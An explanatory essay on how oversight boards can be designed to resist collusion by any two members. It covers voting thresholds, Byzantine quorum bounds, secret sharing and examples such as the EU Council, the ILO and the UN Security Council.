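# How multi-party oversight bodies resist collusion and keep a remedy against any two members

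## What collusion and remedies mean in an oversight body

An oversight body is a group of members or parties that jointly decides whether someone else may act, must stop or must account for their actions. Examples include nuclear safety commissions, company audit committees and parole boards. A party is an organisation or interest that fills seats or otherwise takes part in the oversight, such as a ministry, a professional association or the company under supervision. One reason to have several overseers is that a single one is easy to mislead, bribe or frighten. But several people can agree privately on what to do, and in a small body two of them may be enough to decide everything.

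Constitutional writers have long worked on this problem, mostly with kings and legislatures in mind. It also arises in any proposal for a board with the power to stop a company from training or releasing an AI model.

### A licence for a dangerous plant

This section uses an invented case to explain most of its definitions. A company needs a licence from a three-member board to run a plant that stores chlorine beside a town. The ministry of industry appoints one member, the town council another, and an association of safety engineers the third. The board can also order the plant to shut down once it is running. An inspector reports that a relief valve, which keeps a tank from bursting, has corroded. The board's own rules forbid any plant to run with a corroded relief valve.

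Collusion is a hidden agreement between overseers, or between an overseer and the overseen, to decide against their duty. Suppose the ministry's member and the town's member both read the inspector's report, judge the corrosion superficial and vote for the licence. They may be badly wrong, but they have not colluded, because they made no secret agreement and each voted as duty seemed to require. They could also bargain openly without colluding, with one accepting the licence in return for monthly inspections, if both could defend the result on safety grounds. They would be colluding if they secretly agreed to call the report inconclusive, whatever the engineers' member said.

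Capture is the slower process by which overseers come to serve those they oversee, without anyone having to propose it. For example, the town's member might spend six years hearing about the plant's difficulties from its managers and come to see a corroded valve as they do. Economists do not always separate capture from collusion. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, lists regulators' excessive sympathy for industry among the signs that supervisors form coalitions with the people they supervise. The two can be hard to distinguish, but the difference matters to a designer because capture often involves no secret agreement that an investigator could find or a participant could confess to.

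### Payment, threats and shared interest

In his paper, Tirole models how payment defeats supervision, using a principal who wants the truth, a supervisor who can see it, and an agent who does the work. In his example, a worker makes parts, a production engineer samples them and reports how many are faulty, and the employer sees only the delivery and the report. If the employer can also see every payment, the problem is easy to solve. A fixed salary gives the engineer no reason to lie, and the employer can cut the worker's pay according to the true count.

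If the worker can secretly pay the engineer, the two can split the money the worker saves each time the engineer leaves out a fault. The engineer then reports few faults, whatever the sample contained, and the employer would do better to hire no engineer at all. Tirole calls this an extreme case. If the employer can observe an outcome that depends on the true quality, it can tie the engineer's pay to that outcome and restore some honest reporting. For a chlorine plant, the obvious outcome to use is an accident, but accidents are rare and come far too late.

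Colluders usually trade favours rather than cash, because cash is evidence. Tirole's examples include defence contractors hiring the civil servants who dealt with them, and workers sparing a lenient foreman strikes and complaints. An outsider may see the favour and still be unable to prove collusion, since the contractor can claim that it hired the official for talent. No court will enforce such a bargain, so the two sides usually keep to it because they expect to go on dealing with each other. This is why Tirole thinks long relationships between supervisor and supervised make collusion easier.

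Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish paying for a false report of what supervision found from paying for no monitoring in the first place. On the plant board, a member paid to prevent monitoring would make sure that nobody inspects the valve, so there would be no false report to discover.

Unlike refusing a bribe, defying a threat can leave a member worse off than before. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) traces this distinction to Jeremy Bentham, who compared bribery with what he called terrorism. The paper counts legal harassment and press smears as threats, alongside violence. In one of its cases, FARC guerrillas in Colombia demanded the resignation of 463 mayors in June 2002. Two months later, 222 had resigned and two were dead. A credible threat can take very few resources, since whoever makes it rarely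 has to carry it out.

When bribery becomes harder, outsiders can turn to threats. *Plata y Plomo*, a study of Italian municipal governments, used a regression discontinuity design, comparing governments just on either side of a cutoff at which officials' pay jumps. Higher pay led to a sizable increase in criminal attacks on members of municipal cabinets. The study attributes this to better-paid officials being less willing to serve criminal interests, and it found that they were more likely to prevent corruption in public procurement. A board member who gives in to a threat and keeps quiet about it has entered a hidden agreement, which meets the definition of collusion, but that member needs protection more than punishment.

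Members who share an interest can collude without bribes or threats. Suppose an election is near, the ministry wants the plant's output and the town council wants its jobs. Their two members can reach an understanding in a sentence, leaving no payment to trace and no frightened witness. If each votes wrongly for the same selfish reason without speaking to the other, that falls outside the definition of collusion, but the licence is still issued. Voting rules have an advantage over criminal law here, because if two votes are too few to pass a decision, two bad votes fail whatever the motive.

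### Bad approvals, bad refusals and the voting rule

A wrongful approval occurs when colluding members pass a decision that should fail. On the plant board, this happens if the ministry's and the town's members grant the licence by two votes to one despite the corroded valve. A wrongful blocking occurs when colluding members stop a decision that should pass. For example, the plant is already running, the engineers' member moves to shut it down, and the other two vote no.

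The town faces the same danger either way. What differs is the default, meaning what happens if the board does nothing. Without a licence the plant stays closed, but without a shutdown order it keeps running. The company therefore needs the board's approval before it opens and only the board's inaction afterwards. A rule that makes every decision hard to pass protects the town well at the start and badly from then on. (Blocking can also serve a competitor, who might pay a member to hold up the licence of a perfectly safe plant.)

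A body of *n* members has a threshold, *q*, which is the number of votes it needs to act. With three members, the threshold can only be one, two or three.

| Votes needed, out of three | Colluders needed to pass a bad decision | Colluders needed to stop a good one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

Under the two-vote rule, any two members can approve or block any decision, because the third has only one vote. Requiring unanimity stops a pair from approving decisions without the third member, but lets any one member block every decision. No voting threshold therefore protects a board of three against both approval and blocking by two colluders. The designer can add members or give the third member a remedy besides voting. A remedy is a step that the other members, or an outsider they can reach, can take to expose, suspend, reverse or punish a collusive decision. For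 instance, the engineers' member might have the right to ask a court to suspend the licence.

A supermajority is a threshold higher than a simple majority, such as four votes out of five. The blocking minority is the smallest number of members whose refusal stops a decision. It equals *n* − *q* + 1, so a board of five that needs four votes has a blocking minority of two. A member is pivotal when that member's vote decides the outcome. If the plant board needs two votes and two of its three members have split, the third is pivotal, which makes that member the obvious target for a bribe.

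A quorum is the number of members who must attend before a vote counts, and a poorly chosen one can make a good voting threshold ineffective. If a board of five needs only three members present and decides by a majority of those present, two members can pass a decision when only three attend. If all five must be present, any one member can block a decision by not attending.

A concurrence rule requires each of certain named members or groups to agree before the body can act. A veto lets one member or group stop a decision. If a group says nothing, the decision is held up under a concurrence rule but goes through under a veto. A large enough vote can override some vetoes. Two-thirds of each house of Congress can override an American president's veto, for example, but no vote can override a veto by one of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council.

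### Tribunes, Madison and Calhoun

The Roman republic gave its weaker class a veto and then had to protect the people who held it. John C. Calhoun, a South Carolina senator and American vice-president who died in 1850, gives his account of this in *Union and Liberty* (1992), a collection of his writings. The patricians, Rome's upper order, controlled the early republic and could imprison or sell plebeians who failed to repay their debts. Eventually the army refused to serve and camped outside the city. In the settlement, the patricians let the plebeians elect two tribunes, later ten, who were declared sacred so that no one could lawfully harm them. The tribunes could veto both the passage and the execution of laws.

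A veto gives little protection if the other side chooses who holds it, and Roman tradition records two laws meant to limit patrician influence over who became tribune. A law of 471 BC moved the tribunes' election to an assembly outside the direct influence of the Senate and the patrician magistrates. Another, in 448 BC, barred tribunes from choosing colleagues to fill empty seats, so that patricians could not press them into picking friendly ones.

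*The Federalist 51* (Madison, 1788), a newspaper essay defending the proposed United States Constitution, also begins with appointment. Madison argues that the members of each branch of government should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and should depend on them as little as possible for pay. They also need a personal motive to resist encroachment by the other branches, which is why he writes that "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He distrusts the absolute veto because its holder might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. He prefers to connect a weak branch with part of a stronger one, so that the weak branch has an ally inside the stronger one.

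Madison argued that an unjust majority is hard to assemble in a large republic because it contains many interests and sects. This argument is reasonable for a country but weak for the plant board, where two people make a majority. Madison would probably have agreed, since he expected factious majorities to oppress others more easily in a small society. His example was Rhode Island, if it were left to itself.

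Calhoun thought that dividing government into branches would achieve little, because one majority could control all of them at once. He distinguished the numerical majority, which is a count of votes, from the concurrent majority, which requires the separate consent of each major interest. He also distrusted written limits on power unless the people they protected could enforce them, because the stronger side would interpret the limits away.

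Calhoun answered the obvious objection that nothing would ever get done by pointing to juries, whose twelve members nearly always agree because they have to. I would not apply his answer to an oversight body without checking who suffers from a deadlock.

Members compromise when a deadlock would hurt all of them, but a deadlock over the corroded valve does not hurt a member whose friends own the plant, because the plant keeps running.

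Calhoun also cites Poland, where any member of the legislature, the Diet, could veto a measure and so cancel everything else from the same session. He takes the system's survival for more than two centuries as proof that unanimity is workable. But he concedes that it fell because powerful neighbours could use it to control the election of Polish kings by intrigue. That concession matters more for an oversight body than the system's long survival, because an outsider who wants to block action needs the help of only one member.

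A concurrence rule protects only the groups whose consent it requires. Calhoun defended slavery, and his scheme gave enslaved people no veto.

### What a designer has to settle

Someone who sets up an oversight body, or has to judge an existing one, can take the work in this order:

1. Count: choose the number of members and the threshold so that two members can neither pass a bad decision nor stop a good one.
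2. Consent: decide which groups must each agree, on which decisions, and what happens when they do not.
3. Cost: estimate what it would take to buy or frighten enough members, and compare that with what the overseen party stands to gain.
4. Independence: keep the members' appointment, pay and safety out of the hands of the overseen party and of one another.
5. Remedy: give an outvoted member the evidence and a route to an outside forum, meaning a court, legislature or other body that can take up the decision.
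6. Amendment: make sure that two parties who cannot beat the rules cannot rewrite them either.

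## Setting the number of members and the votes needed

The invented plant board fails because any two of its three members can pass or block a decision. Adding seats can fix this, and the number needed is simple to calculate.

### Two colluders in a single vote

Suppose that *k* of a body's *n* members collude, and that a decision needs *q* votes to pass. Assume the worst case, in which the colluders always vote the wrong way, and assume for now that everyone else always votes the right way.

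When a bad decision comes up, only the colluders vote for it, so it gets *k* votes. It fails as long as the threshold is higher than that:

*q* ≥ *k* + 1

When a good decision comes up, the colluders withhold their votes and the other *n* − *k* members have to carry it alone. They can do so only if the threshold is no higher than their number:

*q* ≤ *n* − *k*

A threshold can meet both conditions only if *k* + 1 is no larger than *n* − *k*, so *n* must be at least 2*k* + 1. Guarding against two colluders therefore takes at least five members, and a board of five must set its threshold at exactly three. Two colluders are then one vote short of passing anything, while the three honest members can act without them. A board of four cannot meet both conditions, because its threshold would have to be at least three and at most two.

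The table applies these conditions to bodies of three to nine members. Its last two columns rest on conditions derived below.

| Members | Thresholds that stop two colluders from approving or blocking | Colluders that a simple majority rule can resist both ways | Empty seats a simple majority rule can bear with two colluders | Thresholds that also stop two contradictory orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
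| 3 | none | 1 | – | none |
| 4 | none | 1 | – | none |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | none |
| 6 | 3 or 4 | 2 | 0 | none |
| 7 | 3, 4 or 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 3 to 6 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 9 | 3 to 7 | 4 | 2 | 6 or 7 |

A simple majority on a board of six is four, so three colluders can block a decision, just as they can on a board of five. Adding a seventh member prevents this, because a majority is still four and the other four members can reach it.

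Larger boards also let the designer set different thresholds for different decisions. If the board does nothing, an unlicensed plant stays closed but a running one keeps running. A board of seven could therefore require five votes to license a plant and only three to close one. Five members would then have to collude to open a dangerous plant or to keep one running, since any three honest members could close it. The drawback is that three colluding members could harm the company by refusing a licence to a safe plant or shutting it down. That seems a fair trade for a chlorine plant beside a town, but it might be a bad one for a body that licenses medicines, where a refusal can also kill people.

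### Empty seats

Members die, resign, fall ill or step aside because of a conflict of interest. If *v* seats are empty and the threshold stays at the same number of votes, only *n* − *k* − *v* honest members remain to pass a good decision. The condition against wrongful blocking becomes:

*q* ≤ *n* − *k* − *v*

If a board of five needs three votes and has one empty seat, any two members can block a decision by colluding, because the two honest members left cannot reach three. A company that wants to keep its plant running may not need to bribe a third member if it can get one appointment delayed.

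Lowering the threshold to two while the seat is empty would not help, because the two colluders could then issue a licence by themselves. With four sitting members, any threshold lets two colluders either issue a licence by themselves or block one. Many bodies decide by a majority of the members in post, so the threshold can fall as seats empty. If two of the five seats are empty, a majority of the remaining three is two, and the colluders control every decision.

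A body that must withstand *k* colluders and *v* vacancies needs at least 2*k* + 1 + *v* members. For two colluders and one vacancy, this gives six members and a threshold of three, but three is half of six, so two halves of a full board could issue opposite orders. Seven members with a threshold of four avoid that problem and can still act against two colluders with one seat empty.

### Members who sign two contradictory orders

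We have assumed so far that every member casts one vote in front of all the others. But boards also decide by circulating papers for signature, and a dishonest member can sign two papers that contradict each other.

Suppose the plant board now has five members, including new ones from the fire service and the local hospital, and any order with three signatures is valid. The ministry's and town's members sign an order to close the plant, and the engineers' member adds a third signature. The same two then sign an order allowing the plant to run, and the hospital's member signs it too after they say the company has replaced the valve. Both orders now have three genuine signatures. The board shows the closure order to worried residents, while the company shows the order allowing the plant to run to its chlorine supplier.

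To prevent this, any two groups large enough to act must have an honest member in common, because an honest member will not sign both orders. Two groups of *q* members contain 2*q* places between them, and only *n* people are available to fill those places, so at least 2*q* − *n* people belong to both groups. If *k* of those people might be colluders, the overlap has to be larger than *k*:

2*q* − *n* ≥ *k* + 1

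The threshold still cannot exceed *n* − *k*, or the colluders could block decisions. Substituting this maximum into the overlap condition gives *n* − 2*k* ≥ *k* + 1, so the body needs at least 3*k* + 1 members. With two colluders, the minimum is seven members, and a body of that size needs a threshold of exactly five.

If two of the seven members collude, five are honest. A valid order needs five signatures, and the colluders can supply only two, so at least three must come from honest members. Two contradictory orders would need at least six honest signatures, so at least one of the five honest members would have to sign both.

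This rule makes no allowance for vacancies. If the body must also function with *v* seats empty, it needs 3*k* + 1 + 2*v* members. For one vacancy, that means nine members and a threshold of six.

Malkhi and Reiter (1998), in *Byzantine quorum systems*, give the same minimum of 3*k* + 1 for servers that hold copies of the same data when an attacker may control some of the servers. They use "quorum" to mean a group of servers large enough to act for all of them. They require that any two quorums share a server that works correctly, and that whichever servers fail, some quorum contains none of them. The second requirement is the same as the condition against wrongful blocking. Computer scientists still use both rules, and *Symmetry all the way down* (2026) restates them with the same bound of *n* > 3*f*, where *f* is the number of faulty participants.

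The figure of seven members assumes that nobody can forge or alter a decision unnoticed, as with a digitally signed document. If the chlorine supplier instead has to telephone members to ask what the board decided, some will lie, and others may not have heard of the latest decision. For unsigned data, Malkhi and Reiter require more than 4*k* servers, so that the up-to-date honest answers outnumber any group of liars. With two colluders, this means nine members and a threshold of seven, which is two more members than signed decisions require. If the person asking does not know how many liars to allow for and takes the most common answer, the minimum rises to 5*k*, or ten members with a threshold of eight.

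### The Byzantine generals

The word "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which studies computer components that send conflicting information to different parts of a system. The paper describes generals camped around a city who can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, but some of the generals, perhaps including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order he sent.

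Three generals cannot manage this if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the first lieutenant receives "attack" from the commander, while the second lieutenant says he received "retreat". Either the commander is loyal and the second lieutenant is lying, or the commander is the traitor and sent them different orders. The first lieutenant sees the same messages in both cases, and since the commander may be loyal, he has to attack. By the same reasoning, a loyal second lieutenant who receives "retreat" has to retreat. So if the commander is the traitor, one loyal lieutenant attacks and the other retreats.

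Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant passes on the order he received to the other two, then follows the majority of the three orders he has seen. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still sees two true orders and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all the lieutenants are loyal and honestly report the orders they received, so they see the same three orders and reach the same result.

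Lamport and colleagues extend the impossibility to larger groups. If six generals had a method that worked despite two traitors, three generals could use it by each playing the parts of two of the six. A single traitor among the three would control only two parts, which the method can handle, so the three could cope with one traitor. Because that is impossible, no such method exists, and two traitors require at least seven generals.

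This bound applies only to what the paper calls oral messages, which a traitor can misreport. If the generals can sign messages and nobody can forge a loyal general's signature, the bound no longer holds. The two lieutenants exchange the orders they hold, find the commander's signature on both "attack" and "retreat", and know that he is a traitor. They can then follow the rule they fixed in advance for that case.

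Signatures remove the need for extra members in Lamport and colleagues' system but not in Malkhi and Reiter's, because the two papers make different assumptions about message delays. Lamport and colleagues assume that a general can detect a missing message. Malkhi and Reiter set no limit on how long a message may take, so nobody can tell a slow server from one that an attacker has silenced.

A board can choose which of these conditions it works under. It can require members to exchange signed votes, pass on every vote they receive and wait for a fixed deadline before any order takes effect. Members then discover double signing before the order takes effect, so a board of five that requires three votes is enough. An open vote with everyone in the same room has the same effect. But if an order takes effect as soon as somebody has collected enough signatures, the board needs seven members and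 must require five votes. Signatures don't lower the earlier minimum of 2*k* + 1, because two dishonest members out of three can outvote the third with authentic votes.

### Splitting a key

A voting threshold depends on somebody refusing to act when there are too few votes. Cryptography can remove that dependence for some actions by dividing a secret, such as the code that starts a machine, among the members.

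*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with an older puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they need 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Each of the 462 possible groups of five needs a lock it cannot open, and no two different groups can share such a lock, because together they have at least six members and should be able to open everything.

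Shamir's method uses a curve instead of locks. For a threshold of three, a dealer draws a random parabola whose height at zero is the secret number, and gives each member one point on it. Any three points determine the parabola and so reveal the secret. Infinitely many parabolas pass through any two points, and Shamir uses a form of modular arithmetic that leaves every possible secret equally likely, so two members who pool their points learn nothing about the secret.

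Shamir recommends 2*q* − 1 pieces for a threshold of *q*, so a threshold of three needs five pieces. The key can still be recovered if any two pieces are destroyed, and it stays secret even if thieves then copy two of the remaining three. A board of people is more fragile, because a copied piece still works for its owner but a bribed member's vote is lost to the honest side. A board of five with two empty seats and two bribed members has only one honest vote left. Shamir also shows how to issue new pieces without changing the secret, so thieves can't combine pieces stolen before and after the change.

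The organisations that manage the internet's domain name system use this kind of threshold for its root key, which lets computers check that the answers they get about web addresses are genuine. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers to activate the hardware that holds the key. BTW Media reports that recovering certain master material takes five of seven separate shareholders. In both cases, two colluders can neither act alone nor block the others. Activation can go ahead with four officers missing, but recovery fails if three shareholders are missing or unwilling. Both thresholds look sensible because activation is routine and recovery should be rare.

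A split key works the same way for good and bad decisions, and it suits only actions that need a secret. For example, it could keep a plant from starting without three members' consent, but it could not shut down a plant that was already running.

### Counting parties instead of members

Shamir mentions a company that gives its president three pieces of a key, each vice-president two and each other executive one. Signing a cheque takes three pieces, so the president can sign alone. Likewise, when one party fills several seats on a board, it is easy to overestimate how many parties must agree to reach the required number of votes.

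Ronin, a blockchain network built for the online game *Axie Infinity*, had nine validators, which are computers that approve transfers. A withdrawal needed five of their signatures, so by the formulas above, four dishonest validators could neither force a withdrawal nor block one. But according to Ronin's *Community Alert*, the game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of the validators. In March 2022 an attacker obtained those four keys and a fifth from Axie DAO, an organisation associated with the game, and withdrew 173,600 units of the cryptocurrency ether and 25.5 million of the dollar-linked currency USDC. This was theft rather than collusion, but the attacker had to compromise only two parties, and the same two could have made the withdrawal by colluding.

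Fortune (2022) reported that Sky Mavis would raise the threshold to eight of nine signatures and add more validators. The higher threshold would make a false withdrawal much harder. But until new validators joined, any two validators could stop every transfer by refusing to sign, and Sky Mavis could do so on its own.

No threshold could have protected that arrangement against every pair of parties. Let *W* be the total number of votes and *P* the number held by the two largest parties together. The threshold must be higher than *P*, or those two could approve whatever they liked, and no higher than *W* − *P*, or they could block any decision. Such a threshold exists only if *P* is less than half of *W*. Sky Mavis and any one other party together held at least five of the nine votes, which is more than half.

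The same obstacle arises with three or four parties, because some pair can always defeat the rule however the designer distributes the votes. Among four parties A, B, C and D, if A and B can pass a decision that C and D oppose, then A and B can wrongfully approve one. If they cannot, C and D can wrongfully block a decision simply by refusing to support it.

In a body with three members, A, B and C, if C can pass a decision alone, then C and either of the others can approve anything together. If C cannot, A and B can block any decision by refusing to approve it.

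The proof does not depend on the number of seats or the weight of each vote. It holds for any rule under which an extra vote in favour never makes a passing proposal fail, including rules that give some parties a veto. If a ministry, a town and an association of engineers share a board, no division of seats will protect each of them against the other two. With only three or four parties, the protection has to come from a remedy outside the vote.

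The smallest arrangement that works has five parties with one vote each and requires three votes for a decision. Any two members are then one vote short of controlling the body, and the other three have enough votes to act against them. Extra seats can stop the arrangement from working, as the next table shows.

| Votes held by each party | Votes of the two largest parties | Threshold that resists every pair |
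|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 of 5 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 of 6 | none |
| 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 4 of 7 | none |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 4 of 9 | 5 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 of 7 | 4 |

Five parties cannot safely share seven seats, because the two largest would always hold four of the seven votes, a majority. Either one party would have three seats or two parties would have two each. A designer who wants seven seats, perhaps to allow for vacancies, needs at least six parties.

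Computer scientists came to count parties because machines also fail in groups. Malkhi and Reiter let the designer list which servers might fail together, for instance because they share a location or an administrator, and in one example they treat each cluster of servers as a single member. *Efficient General-Adversary Multi-Party Computation* (Hirt and Tschudi, 2013) uses a similar list for people who calculate a result jointly while some of them cheat. Depending on the level of security needed, no two groups on the list, or no three, may together include everyone. If any two parties might collude, two pairs can cover at most four parties and three pairs at most six, so the minimums are again five and seven, now counted in parties.

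The list is harder to write than to apply. If the town council pays for the fire service, the town's member and the fire service's member may belong to one party, and so may two members who owe their seats to the same minister. The root key policy deals with this by requiring the three officers to come from organisationally separate parties, with no affiliation to the bodies that run the root.

### Honest disagreement and unknown numbers

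All these formulas assume that the honest members agree. On a board of five, two colluders who want to license the plant need only one honest colleague to misread the inspector's report and judge the corrosion harmless. Lamport and colleagues point out that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and that neither decision could then be called bad.

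That is not very reassuring in safety work, because engineers can be evenly divided over a valve that is about to burst. Colluders can also choose to act on exactly the cases that divide their colleagues, or mislead one of them, as happened to the hospital's member. A cautious designer can count likely mistakes as bad votes. With *k* colluders and *e* honest members who may be wrong at the same time, the body needs 2(*k* + *e*) + 1 members. Two colluders and one mistaken colleague therefore require seven members and a threshold of four. A threshold of five guards against contradictory orders, but it would let those three block a good decision.

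The formulas also require the number of colluders as an input, which nobody setting up a board knows. If, for illustration, each member independently has a one-in-ten chance of being corrupt, a board of five that needs three votes has about a 0.9% chance of having at least three corrupt members, enough to control it. A board of seven that needs four votes has about a 0.3% chance of having at least four. But if the board of seven needs five votes, three corrupt members can block, and the chance of having at least three is about 2.6%. A higher threshold can therefore make blocking more likely, even on a larger board.

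The weakest part of that calculation is the assumption that members act independently. Members who have the same employer or face the same threat may all give in together, and then a board of seven is hardly safer than a board of five. Malkhi and Reiter point out that a system that reveals which failures it can withstand also reveals which ones it cannot, and they consider hiding the assumptions from users. A public body can hardly keep its voting rule secret, so anyone who wants a licence from a board of five can work out that they need to corrupt three members.

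## Requiring separate groups to agree, and handling deadlock

A company that needs three votes from a board of five can approach the three members who are easiest to corrupt. A concurrence rule narrows that choice by requiring every named group to agree, so the company also has to win over the group that is hardest to persuade.

Suppose the plant board grows to nine members, with the ministry, the town council and the engineers' association appointing three each. If any six votes are enough for a licence, the ministry's and the town's members can issue one alone. If a licence needs two votes from each group, it still takes at least six votes, but the ministry's and the town's members also need two of the engineers' members to agree.

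| Rule for nine members in three groups of three | Fewest votes that can pass a decision | Can two whole groups pass it without the third? | Fewest members who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any six votes | 6 | yes | 4 |
| Two votes from each group | 6 | no | 2, if they belong to the same group |

This protection makes it harder to get the board to act. It takes four members to block a decision under the plain threshold, but only two under the concurrence rule. Those two have the same employer or patron, which makes it easier for them to agree privately.

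With only three parties, no voting rule can prevent any two from approving a decision on their own and also prevent any two from blocking one. A concurrence rule prevents any two from approving a decision but lets them block it. That suits a decision to open a plant but not a decision to close one.

### Four governments to block a European law

In the Council of the European Union, a minister from each of the 27 member states votes on laws. According to the Council's explanatory page *Qualified majority*, a law passes if at least 55% of the states (15 of them) vote for it and those states together have at least 65% of the EU's population. The 55% threshold rises to 72% if the European Commission, the EU's executive, did not propose the law.

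This in effect requires support from both large and small states, although neither group is mentioned. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) fixes the population figures for votes in 2026. The five largest states, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, together have 66% of the population, so they can meet the population test alone but still need ten more governments. The other 22 are more than enough to meet the test for number of states, but they fail the population test because they have only 34% of the population.

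On its own, the population test would also let a few large states block almost any law, since governments with more than 35% of the population could stop it by refusing to support it. The EU limits this by requiring at least four states in a blocking minority (Poptcheva and Devaney, 2014). If only three governments vote against a law, it passes even when the other 24 have less than 65% of the population.

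No two states could currently block a decision even without the four-state rule, because the two largest, Germany and France, have only 33.6% of the EU's population. Twenty groups of three states exceed 35%, and the rule prevents each of them from blocking a decision on its own.

| Groups of three that exceed 35% of the population | Number of groups | Combined share |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, France and any one of the next 13 states by population, from Italy down to Bulgaria | 13 | 35.1% to 46.8% |
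| Germany, Italy and one of Spain, Poland, Romania or the Netherlands | 4 | 35.7% to 42.5% |
| Germany, Spain and Poland | 1 | 37.6% |
| France, Italy and either Spain or Poland | 2 | 36.7% to 39.2% |

Without the rule, Germany and France could block a law with the help of Bulgaria, which has 1.4% of the population. With the rule they need two helpers, but the extra one can be very small. Germany, France and Italy could block a law by adding Malta, which has 0.13%. Small states can also block a law on their own. Any 13 governments can leave it short of the 15 votes it needs, and the 13 smallest represent less than a tenth of the population.

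Even so, two or three governments cannot pass or block a law in the Council by colluding. The Council can prevent both because it has 27 members, and few oversight bodies have that many.

A group too small to block a law can still delay it. CVCE, a Luxembourg research centre on European integration, describes how this works under the Ioannina compromise. Since April 2017, governments with 55% of the population or 55% of the number of states needed for a blocking minority have been able to postpone a vote while the Council looks for a solution. A blocking minority needs 35% of the population, so the threshold for a delay is 19.25%, which Germany and Croatia could reach together on current figures. Two colluding governments can therefore delay a law that they cannot defeat. The Council is meant to find a solution within "a reasonable time", but an oversight body that copied the arrangement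 would do better to set a fixed number of days, because an indefinite delay would have the same effect as a veto.

### Governments, employers and workers

The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, writes treaties on working conditions, called conventions. Its constitution lets each member state send four delegates to the annual conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. Each delegate votes individually, and a convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast to pass.

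It does not require all three groups to agree, though it appears to. If everyone attends and each group votes as a bloc, governments have 50% of the votes and employers and workers have 25% each, with the following results.

| Groups that collude | Share of votes | Can they pass a convention? | Can they block one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments and employers | 75% | yes | yes |
| Governments and workers | 75% | yes | yes |
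| Employers and workers | 50% | no | yes |

A group can hold seats without having a veto. Governments and employers could adopt a convention that every workers' delegate opposed. Blocking a convention takes more than a third of the votes, which governments have on their own but neither employers nor workers do.

The ILO does have a true concurrence rule for admitting states from outside the United Nations. Its constitution, reprinted in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad (1975), requires the votes of two-thirds of the delegates attending the conference, including two-thirds of the government delegates. Without the second condition, employers and workers could admit a state with the support of only a third of the governments.

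In practice, delegates seldom divide so neatly into blocs. On 12 June 2026 the conference adopted a convention on work arranged through online platforms by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions (The Online Citizen, *ILO adopts landmark convention on decent work in the platform economy*, 2026). If the groups attended in their usual proportions, employers had more than 110 of those 450 delegates, so they cannot have opposed the convention as a bloc.

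The ILO also has a safeguard against governments that leave a seat empty to tilt the balance between groups. If a state sends an employers' delegate but no workers' delegate, or the reverse, the delegate who attends may speak but not vote. The conference can also refuse, by a two-thirds vote, any delegate it considers improperly nominated. An oversight body with reserved seats needs a similar rule, or a party could weaken a group by failing to appoint its member.

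### Nine votes and five vetoes

The United Nations Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly, in which every UN member has a vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. The UN Charter requires nine votes in favour for any decision that isn't procedural, including the concurring votes of the permanent members.

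Read literally, this is a concurrence rule, which requires every permanent member to vote in favor. In practice the Security Council treats it as a veto, so a permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution. The International Court of Justice accepted this reading in 1971. The option to abstain is useful to a government that dislikes a resolution but does not want to be blamed for blocking it.

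No two members of the UN Security Council can pass a resolution by themselves. Of the 105 possible pairs, 60 include a permanent member and can block a resolution, but a permanent member can do that alone. The other 45 pairs consist of elected members, who can block a resolution only if seven of them refuse to support it.

The UN Security Council's voting rule protects strongly against wrongful approval, because a resolution needs nine votes and any of the five permanent members, who are often rivals, can veto it. It gives almost no protection against wrongful blocking, because a state facing sanctions needs only one friend with a permanent seat to stop them. The founders accepted this because they did not want the UN to take military action against a great power. A board that supervises a company has no comparable reason to give one party that protection.

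### The price of agreement

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out the standard account of the drawbacks of different decision rules. They ask which rule a person would choose before knowing which decisions will come up. One drawback is the harm the person expects from being outvoted. This expected harm falls as more people have to agree, and reaches zero under unanimity, because nobody then has to accept a decision that hurts them.

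The other cost is the time and effort of reaching agreement. It rises with the number of people who must agree, most steeply near unanimity, where each remaining member can hold out for a better deal. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two costs. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that it should vary with the kind of decision, with near-unanimity for decisions that can harm a person most gravely. They also conclude that there is no special reason to prefer a simple majority.

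An oversight body must also count the harm that occurs while it fails to act. A board of seven honest members, each of whom independently misjudges one case in five, illustrates how fast this harm grows.

| Votes needed, out of seven | Chance that a bad proposal passes | Chance that a good proposal fails |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 14.8% |
| 6 | 0.04% | 42.3% |
| 7 | 0.001% | 79.0% |

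If good and bad proposals are equally common, requiring five votes instead of four blocks four additional good proposals for every additional bad one. The fifth vote is therefore worth requiring only if approving a bad proposal does more than four times as much harm as refusing a good one. The harm would have to be more than 64 times as great to justify a sixth vote, and more than 1,024 times as great to justify a seventh.

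On these figures, requiring five votes to open a chlorine plant but only three to close it makes sense if the more dangerous mistake is over four times as bad as the other. These ratios depend heavily on the assumed error rate, but the general pattern does not. Each additional required vote adds less protection than the one before and blocks more good decisions.

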